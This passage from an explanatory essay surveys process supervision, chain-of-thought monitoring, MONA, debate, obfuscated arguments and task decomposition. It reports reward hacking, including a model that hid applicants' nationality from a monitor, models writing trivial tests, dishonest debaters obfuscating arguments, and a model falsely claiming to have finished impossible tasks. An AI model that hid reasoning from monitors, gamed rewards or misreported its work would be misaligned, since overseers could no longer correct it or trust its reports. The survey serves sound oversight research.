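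But the experiment didn't test what happens when a model learns from step rewards. The model that wrote the solutions stayed the same, and only the reward model improved. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes process supervision as directly training a model to produce a chain of thought "endorsed by humans", but the study had only trained a model to pick out such chains. The later objection is about what a model learns once its own reward depends on how its reasoning looks, which a good way of choosing among finished solutions doesn't address.

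Process-oriented learning was also among the research directions Anthropic was most excited about, according to *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*. Much like Ought, Anthropic reasoned that if developers reward a system for using methods that people understand, it has to justify its steps to them and gains nothing from succeeding in ways they can't follow.

People who were involved disagree about how widely this preference was shared. After the 2025 position paper came out, one commentator recalled a consensus in the safety community that process-based training should take priority. A Google DeepMind researcher recalled instead that perhaps five to ten people there favoured process-based training for safety reasons, while many at OpenAI thought outcome-based training was safer because it kept training pressure off the chain of thought. The published papers can't settle which recollection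 is right. Still, the recollections suggest that both views coexisted for some time, so the change after o1 was probably less of a reversal than the papers alone would suggest.

### Why developers are now wary of rewarding chains of thought

Suppose a model learns to cheat on programming tasks and describes its plan in its chain of thought. The developer could run a monitor during training and lower the reward whenever it finds such a plan. The model can then avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing the plan down. The second option gets more reward if cheating still produces a higher final score. In either case the monitor stops finding plans, so the developer can no longer use it to tell whether the model has stopped cheating.

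Korbak and colleagues warn that process supervision could make chains of thought less faithful, citing the March 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues. The warning also covers rewards that seem harmless, such as those for short chains, a certain style or leaving out offensive content. A penalty on length, for example, could lead a model to skip important steps.

Training can also put pressure on the chain of thought when no reward depends on it. The same network usually writes both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too. If raters can see the reasoning, it may influence their ratings, and through them any reward model trained on those ratings. Even if a developer uses a monitor only to find and repair tasks that can be cheated on before training again, the cheating that survives many rounds will tend to be the kind the monitor missed.

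If companies showed chains of thought to the public, users might report problems. But this could also make things worse, because companies would have a reason to train their models to write text that looks safe, to avoid embarrassment. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against it.

They don't ask for a ban on process supervision. They think it is plausible, but far from clear, that some forms could substantially improve a model's behaviour, and they say a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement. They also warn that committing firmly to preserve chains of thought as they are could rule out better methods. Their disagreement with Ought is therefore about how much to risk, and how soon. A developer who relies on monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour has more to lose from training the chain of thought than one with another way to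 check the model's work.

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how a monitor can stop flagging unwanted behaviour even though the behaviour continues. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to assess invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the rewritten text. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

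With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon stopped triggering the monitor, and the average penalty fell below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. Yet its decisions scored higher than is possible without using nationality. To confirm that the model was using it, the experimenters changed only the nationality on each application, and performance dropped sharply. The rewritten text still conveyed nationality, in a form the monitor didn't detect.

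This is also a warning for factored cognition. The second step ran in a separate context without the original application, the kind of isolation that factored decomposition relies on. Isolation limits a step to the text it receives, but if training rewards the two steps together for the final result, the first can learn to put information in that text that a reader would not notice. Ought had warned that tuning a whole system for a better score tends to make its parts lose their meaning, and this happened here with only two parts.

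The experiment is less decisive on whether penalties from a monitor teach concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The reward for good decisions was apparently enough to produce the hidden signal without a penalty. The result shows that a monitor that flags nothing can be misleading after training on outcomes, but not how much the monitor's penalty contributed. The task was also artificial, because the experimenters made sure that using nationality would be rewarded.

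### MONA, which rewards steps but not their consequences

The method that Farquhar and colleagues were testing, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), keeps more of Ought's idea than CoT monitoring does. Ought's 2022 essay describes two ways to build a business adviser. One is to train it on financial returns, so that it learns actions that look good in hindsight. The other is to train it on actions that look good in advance to a supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly with the help of AI tools. MONA turns the second approach into a rule for reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues trace the aim to a 2014 proposal by Christiano for agents that choose actions their overseer would approve of.

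In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, training adjusts the first action to increase

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This is how a model learns to plan. It is also how it learns to prepare the ground for cheating, by taking a harmless-looking action now that makes a high score easy to get later. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, because each of at least two actions is necessary for the unearned reward and neither is enough alone.

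MONA sets the discount factor γ to zero, so each action gets credit only for its own reward. A model trained this way would have little reason to do anything useful for the longer term, so an overseer adds a second reward based on how much the action seems likely to help with the rest of the task. Because this reward depends on the overseer's judgment instead of on what later happened, a preparatory action gets credit only if the overseer can see why it's a good idea.

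In one of the experiments, a model received a programming problem, wrote tests for a solution, and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the tests counted one-tenth as much as the reward for the code. Suppose an easy set of tests and a thorough set both earn the full 0.1, and the code then earns 1.0 with the easy set and 0.6 with the thorough one. If we ignore γ, ordinary training credits the easy tests with 1.1 and the thorough tests with 0.7, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both with 0.1, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy.

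The model trained in the ordinary way learned to write correct but trivial tests, some of which shared the same expected output. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on good tests that neither model had seen. Both models had received the same feedback on each step. On the loan task, the model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

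This means that step rewards weren't enough to make training safe. Farquhar and colleagues argue that if developers reward good-looking steps but also let the final outcome influence every step, the model learns to follow a process that looks good while hiding how it gets a high score. In their view, process supervision must also limit the influence of outcomes. This partly reconciles Ought's proposal with the later warnings, because rewarding a chain of thought is worst when misbehaviour still earns a high score.

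How overseers judge a step matters a great deal. In one version of the loan experiment, the overseer's approval of a rewritten application was set by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The hidden signal came back, because the first step could again increase its reward by influencing the second. Overseers therefore have to predict whether a step will help, without seeing what it led to.

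Delegating the prediction is also risky. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a rewritten application would do, traders might spot the hidden nationality and bet on a high score. The overseer would then reward the rewrite without knowing that it contained the hidden nationality.

The overseer's predictions don't have to be perfect. The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to do this. With MONA and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. When the experimenters added errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task. Even with large errors, the experimenters found a setting at which it succeeded without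 blocking the camera.

Mathematical results also show how much performance MONA could preserve. If the overseer's approval correctly reflects the long-run value of each action, assuming the best possible actions follow, MONA produces the best possible behaviour. If the approval instead reflects how well a particular expert would do from that point on, MONA does at least as well as the expert, so the method isn't limited to copying people. Both results assume very accurate approval, and neither shows how to get it on a problem the overseer doesn't understand.

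Decomposition might help because people have to understand the steps they are judging. Uesato and colleagues had already named amplification and debate among the ways to improve that understanding, along with broader ones such as working with experts and training people. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. This resembles Ought's problem of reducing a long task to short ones that make sense on their own, although under MONA the steps can share a context and the model can decide what to do in each.

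MONA does not prevent cheating that fits within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that returned the expected output for each test. An agent can also gain by making one action look better to the overseer than it is. MONA also gives up good strategies that people can't recognise in advance. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer who had to approve moves beforehand would probably have given that move no credit.

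For these reasons, and because they considered current risks limited, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, and warned against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning unless developers were willing to tolerate hidden reasoning. The position paper six months later, which also had Rohin Shah as a senior author, gave similar advice. He and his colleagues saw monitoring and process supervision as compatible. Monitoring could serve while people were still able to detect most misbehaviour, and something like MONA might be necessary later.

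### What became of step rewards

Unlike MONA, most research on process supervision continued to use process reward models, which score individual steps as Lightman's did, usually to improve performance. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a model trained directly on such scores can learn to exploit the reward model's systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) identifies the same problem and replaces the learned reward model with programmed checks, based on the type of input and output that each operation declares. A program can apply these checks reliably, but they suit steps with a formal structure, which few steps in an argument about economic policy have.

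Cost has pushed the research further from its original purpose. Paying people to label hundreds of thousands of steps is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to create the labels automatically. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that it's often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so researchers have to estimate the action's value from the eventual outcome. A developer who scores every step this way can still be doing outcome-based training, because the labels let outcomes back into the reward. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such labels from MONA for this reason.

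## The view that agents make decomposition more important

Supervisors may learn from a chain of thought that a model plans to cheat, but they can't use it to tell whether a step is correct if they couldn't have judged that step themselves. As agents take on longer tasks, supervisors can't judge more of their steps, and most known ways of helping a weak judge with such steps split the judgement into parts. People who hold this view conclude that better models have made the problem behind factored cognition more pressing.

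### Intent and correctness

Even when CoT monitoring works, it offers a fairly specific assurance. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For example, developers who want to rule out that a model copies itself out of their company's computers would first show that it can't do this without writing out its reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch any reasoning about it. The rest of the chain of thought can be irrelevant, unfaithful or mistaken without weakening the case, because the monitor is only looking for plans to escape.

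*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) (2026), argues that having agents do more and more of the research on making AI safe could lead developers to deploy a dangerous model. This could happen even if none of the research agents is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The paper gives the example of an agent that writes a test of whether another model is scheming and saves it as scheming_test.py. The model taking the test might see the name and behave well for that reason, which would make the result worthless. A monitor would find no bad intention, because the agent had none. A human reviewer could easily miss the problem too, because few people would choose such a name.

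Some failures involve both intent and correctness. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its model GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. If a model knows it hasn't finished, it may well write that in its chain of thought, where a monitor can find it.

### Why longer tasks are harder to judge

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus. The worrying ones are those where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, safe model reveals about a much more capable one.

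Work that looks crisp also requires such judgements. An agent that tests a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to put the model in and how to interpret its response. At first, people would still make the most important decisions. Later, agents might choose what to measure and assemble the evidence that the next model is safe, while people reviewed the results much as a funder reviews the research it has paid for.

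Training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers miss, just as training against a monitor leaves in place the cheating that the monitor misses. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper and was until recently AISI's chief scientist, described a similar effect in Go. A program that trains against one weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to strong players. A human judge whose abilities stay the same while the model improves is like that weak opponent.

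This part of the argument doesn't apply to every long task. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. With such a measure, a developer can check whether an agent's method helped and doesn't need to follow every step that led to it. According to the paper, its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The third view therefore matters most for work that has no good measure of success, including the policy advice that Ought started with.

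The last premise is that a judge can evaluate problems beyond its unaided ability only if they are decomposed. A call for proposals from UK AISI describes scalable oversight as reducing harder problems "to easier ones where human judgment can be relied upon". Amplification reduces a question to subquestions. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate a hard task with the help of models they have already trained on easier parts of the evaluation. Debate narrows a disagreement to one point.

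There are alternatives to decomposition. The same call mentions giving the judge an AI assistant, which might point out an error. Bowkis and colleagues also discuss generalisation, in which developers train a model on tasks that people can judge and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to tasks that they can't. Irving is sceptical of this. He told 80,000 Hours that Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind model, had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, but when his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. He allows that generalisation may improve as models do, and one anecdote about a much weaker model is limited evidence. But a developer who relies on generalisation has to predict how the model will behave on tasks where nobody can check the prediction directly, whereas decomposition at least offers a way to check a particular answer.

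### How debate uses decomposition

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue about an answer in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. In the recursive version, one model defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims, and its opponent picks the subclaim it considers false. They repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to settle.

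Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a review of computer code. In a version of their example, an agent has rewritten part of an online shop and claims that the shop now charges every customer the right sales tax. The opponent disagrees, and the debate goes like this:

| Round | Claim in dispute | Subclaims that the defender offers | Subclaim that the opponent attacks |
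|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop charges every customer the right tax | The code identifies the customer's region; it finds the rate for that region; it calculates the amount correctly | It finds the rate for that region |
| 2 | The code finds the rate for the customer's region | The table of rates is up to date; the code asks for the right row; the lookup function returns the row that the code asks for | The lookup function returns the row that the code asks for |
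| 3 | The lookup function returns the row that the code asks for | The manual says that it does; the code uses the function as the manual describes; the shop runs the version that the manual covers | The shop runs the version that the manual covers |

The judge now only has to compare two version numbers. If the defender had split every claim into three, there would be 27 claims at the bottom of the tree, but the defender wrote only nine subclaims and the judge settled one. With ten rounds, the full tree would have 59,049 claims at the bottom, but the defender would write only 30 and the judge would still settle one.

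That one claim can decide the debate because of how the tree is built. If the shop charges the wrong tax, and the three subclaims together would guarantee the right tax, at least one subclaim must be false. An opponent who knows which one is false can attack it, and can repeat this each round until the defender has to defend a false claim that the judge can check. If the shop charges the right tax, an honest defender can offer subclaims that are all true, so the opponent has no false one to attack. An opponent may also object that the subclaims don't together imply the claim, and the debate can then turn to that objection.

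Debate therefore requires much less human judgment than Ought's 2020 experiment, in which judges assessed every step of an argument. Here the judge accepts the other 26 claims without checking them, because an opponent with a strong incentive to find mistakes chose not to challenge them. Without some such shortcut, the method might not be feasible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation can be short for an AI system yet far too long to write out in a form that people can judge.

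The original mathematical results show that a judge with limited computing power can reach correct verdicts on problems far beyond what it could solve alone. But the results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always tell which subclaim is false.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported experiments in which people debated physics problems before a human judge. The experimenters found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them. For example, dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement and decide later what they had meant by it. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater who didn't know which part of the argument was in dispute. The experimenters then found a dishonest strategy that they could not prevent.

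The strategy is for the dishonest debater to make a long argument that contains a few false steps, without knowing where they are. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false steps either, and can only say that each step has a small chance of being false. The dishonest debater replies that someone who knew of a mistake could point to it. Any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

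For example, a quick test can show that the product of two very large primes isn't itself prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that this number is prime, splits all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false. To identify which one, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time for numbers this large.

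Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They were more worried by their physics debates. They describe a general recipe in which the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, ten subclaims will all be true only about once in a thousand cases. The argument will therefore almost always depend on at least one false subclaim, but the debater won't know which.

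Honest arguments can look much the same. Experts often reach a conclusion quickly by using concepts and instincts that took them years to acquire. When they explain their reasons to a layperson, the argument becomes long, and an error in any of many places could ruin it. Two of the honest arguments in the experiments already had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. To reach the right verdict, a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim, which is probably unrealistic. Stuhlmüller's reader who has not worked through the first half of the textbook has a similar difficulty.

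Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may only be able to trust an argument if random checks would find a flaw when it had one. An argument can meet this condition if it is small, or if it would take many errors to overturn its conclusion. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them, and that this problem limits amplification as well as debate.

Obfuscation is a more serious objection to the third view than the argument from performance, because it applies to decomposition as a way of checking work. The problem was still unsolved in 2026, at least for methods in general. Irving told 80,000 Hours that it could affect any scalable oversight method if developers push it far enough, and said, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He also said that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns. Experiments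 with these models therefore can't show how badly obfuscation would affect stronger ones.

A 2024 proposal by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoids the problem by giving up recursion. The defender must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For the online shop, that would mean documenting in detail why every piece of the code works. An honest debater can then win without enormous computing power, but most of the saving from debate is lost.

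### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues keeps recursion and changes what the opponent has to do. The defender, whom they call Alice or the prover, still splits up claims. The opponent, called Bob or the estimator, no longer has to find a false subclaim. He only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. A debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true. Alice receives a small reward that is more likely the more Bob's estimate favours her answer.
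2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims. She also states whether Bob's probability was too low, too high or about right.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. These estimates imply a new probability for the original claim. If it has moved in the direction that Alice stated, she gains points in proportion to the change. If it has moved the other way, she loses points. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.
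4. Alice chooses one subclaim to continue with, and the process repeats. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

For the last round, the protocol gets the details the judge needs by asking Alice in a fresh context, without the rest of the debate, so her answers can't depend on how the debate has gone. This is one place where the protocol still uses the separate contexts of factored cognition.

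To see how the protocol deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can consistently say that the whole claim is certainly false and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true, because he also says that exactly one of the ten is false. Alice picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the judge finds the subclaim true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 otherwise. Her average gain is (0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0, and betting the other way is no better. She therefore can't expect to gain from her argument, even though Bob never found the flaw.

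If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, the same bet earns her 0.1 every time. The gain is small considering that Bob gave a true claim no chance at all, because his estimate for each subclaim was off by only ten percentage points. Bob could also make Alice lose points in an earlier round by moving his estimates further from the truth. The protocol therefore weights each round more heavily than the one before, so that an honest Alice comes out ahead in the end.

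The argument's stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure with a number ρ, determines how much more each round has to count. If each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10, because ten 10% chances of error can add up to certainty if no two errors occur together. An argument that rests on a majority can be much more stable. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, about a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies support it, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

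The number of debates needed for training depends heavily on stability. Leaving constants aside, developers need about ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10. Developers would also need about 100,000 if they used ordinary debate and had the opponent pick one of ten subclaims at random in each round.

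Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. If Alice has a stable way to split the claim and can answer every subclaim correctly, telling the truth gives her at least a known minimum score on average, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with only somewhat more computing power who can limit her average score according to how often her answers are right. The second result doesn't require stability. The protocol errs on the side of rejecting fragile arguments, even correct ones. This could exclude many mathematical proofs, in which every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof-checking software.

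These results partly answer the objection by showing that a dishonest debater need not benefit from obfuscation if the opponent can express doubt without locating the error. They don't make every true answer checkable, and they are consistent with Barnes and Christiano's view that arguments are easier to trust when they still hold despite some errors.

The proofs also rest on conditions that may be hard to meet in practice:

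- The results hold on average over many questions, so the judge can still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one.
- The bound on Bob's computing power grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, so Alice can only split a claim into a few parts at a time.
- The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by a method that requires the true answers. Developers would have to find him through training instead, and the training would have to settle into a state in which Bob responds well to whatever strategy Alice has adopted.
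- The human judgement in the last round has to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors as an open problem.
- Debaters might hide information in the subclaims, much as the model in the loan experiment hid an applicant's nationality. This is also an open problem.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability incorrectly. The July 2026 version corrects the definition and the proof. The results are still purely mathematical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to later work.

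Even if every part of an argument is sound, the argument can also be weaker than it looks because the errors in its evidence are related. Suppose three experiments each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous tendency in a new model. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it in one case in 1,000. If they rely on the same mistaken assumption, all three could miss it in one case in ten. Research agents that share their weights and training are especially likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing protocols, including debate, have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are related. With any method that splits up checking, a reviewer who sees one experiment at a time may have no reason to suspect that the others share its weakness.

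### Who pursues this line now

The people and organisations behind the third view mostly speak of scalable oversight, alignment or debate. UK AISI's alignment team is among the clearest examples. In 2025, UK AISI introduced the team's work and described its initial focus as using scalable oversight to train honest AI systems. The team's series of posts included prover-estimator debate and a sketch of a safety case based on debate. Jacob Pfau, in a talk he gave as a member of the team, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, called existing methods "inadequate for scalable oversight, even ignoring deceptive alignment". Like Bowkis and colleagues, he is concerned that people lack a good way to judge difficult work even when the model isn't trying to deceive them.

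AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities. The fund's call for proposals uses debate as an example of making hard judgements easier. Another part of its research agenda, UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, lists adversarial debate among the oversight methods to test. In February 2026, the fund announced its first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications, and total funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, one grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning.

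Many of the other grants are for quite different work, such as economic models of AI behaviour or more predictable ways of training. The fund's future is also uncertain. According to the February announcement, a new round of applications would open in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's website, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

Some of the team's members have since left for a larger effort called Resolution, which Irving, Pfau and others from AISI founded in June 2026 with researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. Its research portfolio includes amplification, debate, learning theory, game theory and several other approaches. Resolution has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, but will receive $52 million of this only if its hiring and its need for computing power grow enough.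 Neither the launch announcement nor the grant announcement mentions factored cognition. The grant covers the whole portfolio, so its size doesn't show how much will go to research on decomposition.

AI companies are involved too. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Piliouras, who helped write the prover-estimator paper, work at Google DeepMind. Irving told 80,000 Hours that, as far as he can tell, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to combine training models to have a good character, some form of scalable oversight in which models help to supervise themselves, and a lot of monitoring. He thinks this could work, but knows of no strong argument that it will keep working once models are more capable than the people supervising them.

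## Can systems built from separate small steps still compete?

An agent's work would be easier to check if the agent did it in small, separate steps. But developers are unlikely to build agents that way if it makes them perform much worse. Ought's experiments suggested that it would, although the workers were people who had only a few minutes each. Since 2025, researchers have run comparisons in which language models do all the work, and in some of these the split and unsplit systems get similar amounts of computation. Splitting the work helps greatly on some tasks and lowers performance by a few percentage points on others. On tasks where each action depends closely on the one before, it can ruin performance.

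### How errors add up

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000. A model that looks nearly perfect on short tests will therefore almost always fail at a task that long if a single error ruins the result.

Separate steps offer a remedy. If each step is a self-contained question, a designer can put it to the model three times and take the majority answer. At worst, the vote goes wrong whenever two or more of the three tries are wrong. If errors are independent, the probability of that is

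3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

This raises the reliability of each step from 99% to about 99.97%, which makes a large difference over a long task:

| How the system does each step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 37% | Almost none |
| Majority of three, errors independent | 97% | 74% |
| Majority of three, a tenth of errors on steps the model always gets wrong | 88% | 29% |
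| Majority of three, all errors shared | 37% | Almost none |

The third row shows why correlated errors matter. If each step has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing misleading wording that makes the model fail every time, asking again doesn't correct those failures. Even with unlimited votes, the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly is at most 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Three copies of the same model are likely to share at least some of their errors.

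It's harder to get the same benefit by voting on whole attempts. At 100 steps, over a third of attempts succeed, and the correct answer may still win if the wrong answers differ from one another. At 1,000 steps, there is almost never a correct attempt to vote for.

However, the arithmetic holds only if no errors are corrected, and a model working in one stream can notice a mistake and go back. If it caught and fixed nine errors in ten, its chance of success would be about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Self-correction can therefore remove some of the same errors as voting, and only experiments can show which works better.

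### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier in 2025, other researchers had asked reasoning models to write out every move. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

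The new system, MAKER, used a fresh call to a language model for each move. The call contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model. For each move, MAKER collected answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, the right answer wins with probability

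1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

When p is 99%, requiring a three-vote lead gives a 34% chance of making all the moves correctly, and requiring a four-vote lead gives a 99% chance. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain affordable. Assigning several moves at once costs much more under this method, because two attempts count as the same vote only if they match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that assigning 1,000 moves at a time would cost more than 10,000 times as much as assigning one at a time.

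In their tests, gpt-4.1-mini was accurate enough for a lead of three. MAKER then completed the puzzle without an error.

Some errors were correlated. If errors had been independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves, but this happened more often. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a confused model tends to write long or wrongly formatted answers, so they discarded such answers and asked again, where many developers would have repaired the format. This barely changed the average error rate, but it removed some of the shared errors. One move still took 18 votes because the model kept misreading which disk was on top of a peg, and nobody knows why that position caused so much trouble.

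Meyerson and colleagues knew the complete decomposition before they started. They told the models to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other move, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't move that disk. A few lines of ordinary code can do the same, but they did not let the models write code because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan reliably, separately from whether they can find one. The result shows that cheap models can follow a plan extremely reliably when people already know how to divide the task.

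They also ran a small pilot in which the model had to work out for itself how to break the task into steps. In some calls, it proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, and in others it voted on the proposals and on the solutions. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step towards automatic decomposition, although schools already teach children how to break multiplication into parts.

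Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring the winning answer to lead by four votes lowers accuracy to about 16%. This seriously limits voting on the fuzzy judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues, where most attempts may share a mistaken assumption.

### Models that split up their own input

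*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that lets the model decide how to divide a task. The method stores a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment, and at first the model sees little more than the prompt's length and opening words. The model writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send pieces to further model calls (sub-calls), each with its own context. The code can launch thousands of sub-calls in a loop and store the answers, so the main model doesn't have to read them all.

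The tests used GPT-5, a reasoning model, with the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. One task was to answer questions about computer code, and another required facts from several documents among 1,000. The other two were OOLONG, where the answer depends on nearly every line of the text, and a harder version, where it depends on nearly every pair of lines. The scores are percentages, except in the last column, which combines precision and recall.

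| Method | Computer code | 1,000 documents | Every line | Every pair of lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the prompt directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary coding agent, prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method without sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive method with one level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive method with up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

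GPT-5 scored zero on 1,000 documents only because the text was too long for it to read at once. On the first two tasks, nearly all the improvement came from keeping the prompt outside the model's context. A coding agent that did this scored slightly higher than the recursive method with one level of sub-calls. Sub-calls helped more when the model had to use the whole text, adding 20 points on the third task and 14 on the fourth. The fourth task had only 20 questions, so its scores are rough. With a different model, Qwen3-Coder, sub-calls lowered the score on computer code from 66 to 56.

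On the last two tasks, the recursive method cost two to three times as much per question as reading the prompt directly, so some of its gain may come from extra computation. But spending more was not enough by itself, since another kind of coding agent, which could also make sub-calls but had the whole prompt in its context, cost over three times as much as the recursive method on the last task and scored 28.4. GPT-5 is a reasoning model and gained a great deal from decomposition, which counts against the view that such models have no use for it.

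GPT-5 split these prompts without being told how, but the OOLONG questions make a good split fairly obvious. If a question requires a label for each line, a program can process the lines in batches. *Recursive Language Models* therefore shows that a model can find and use a simple division when the task has one. Later research trains models to work recursively. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the model opens a local context for each subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer to the parent context.

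### Comparisons between single agents and teams

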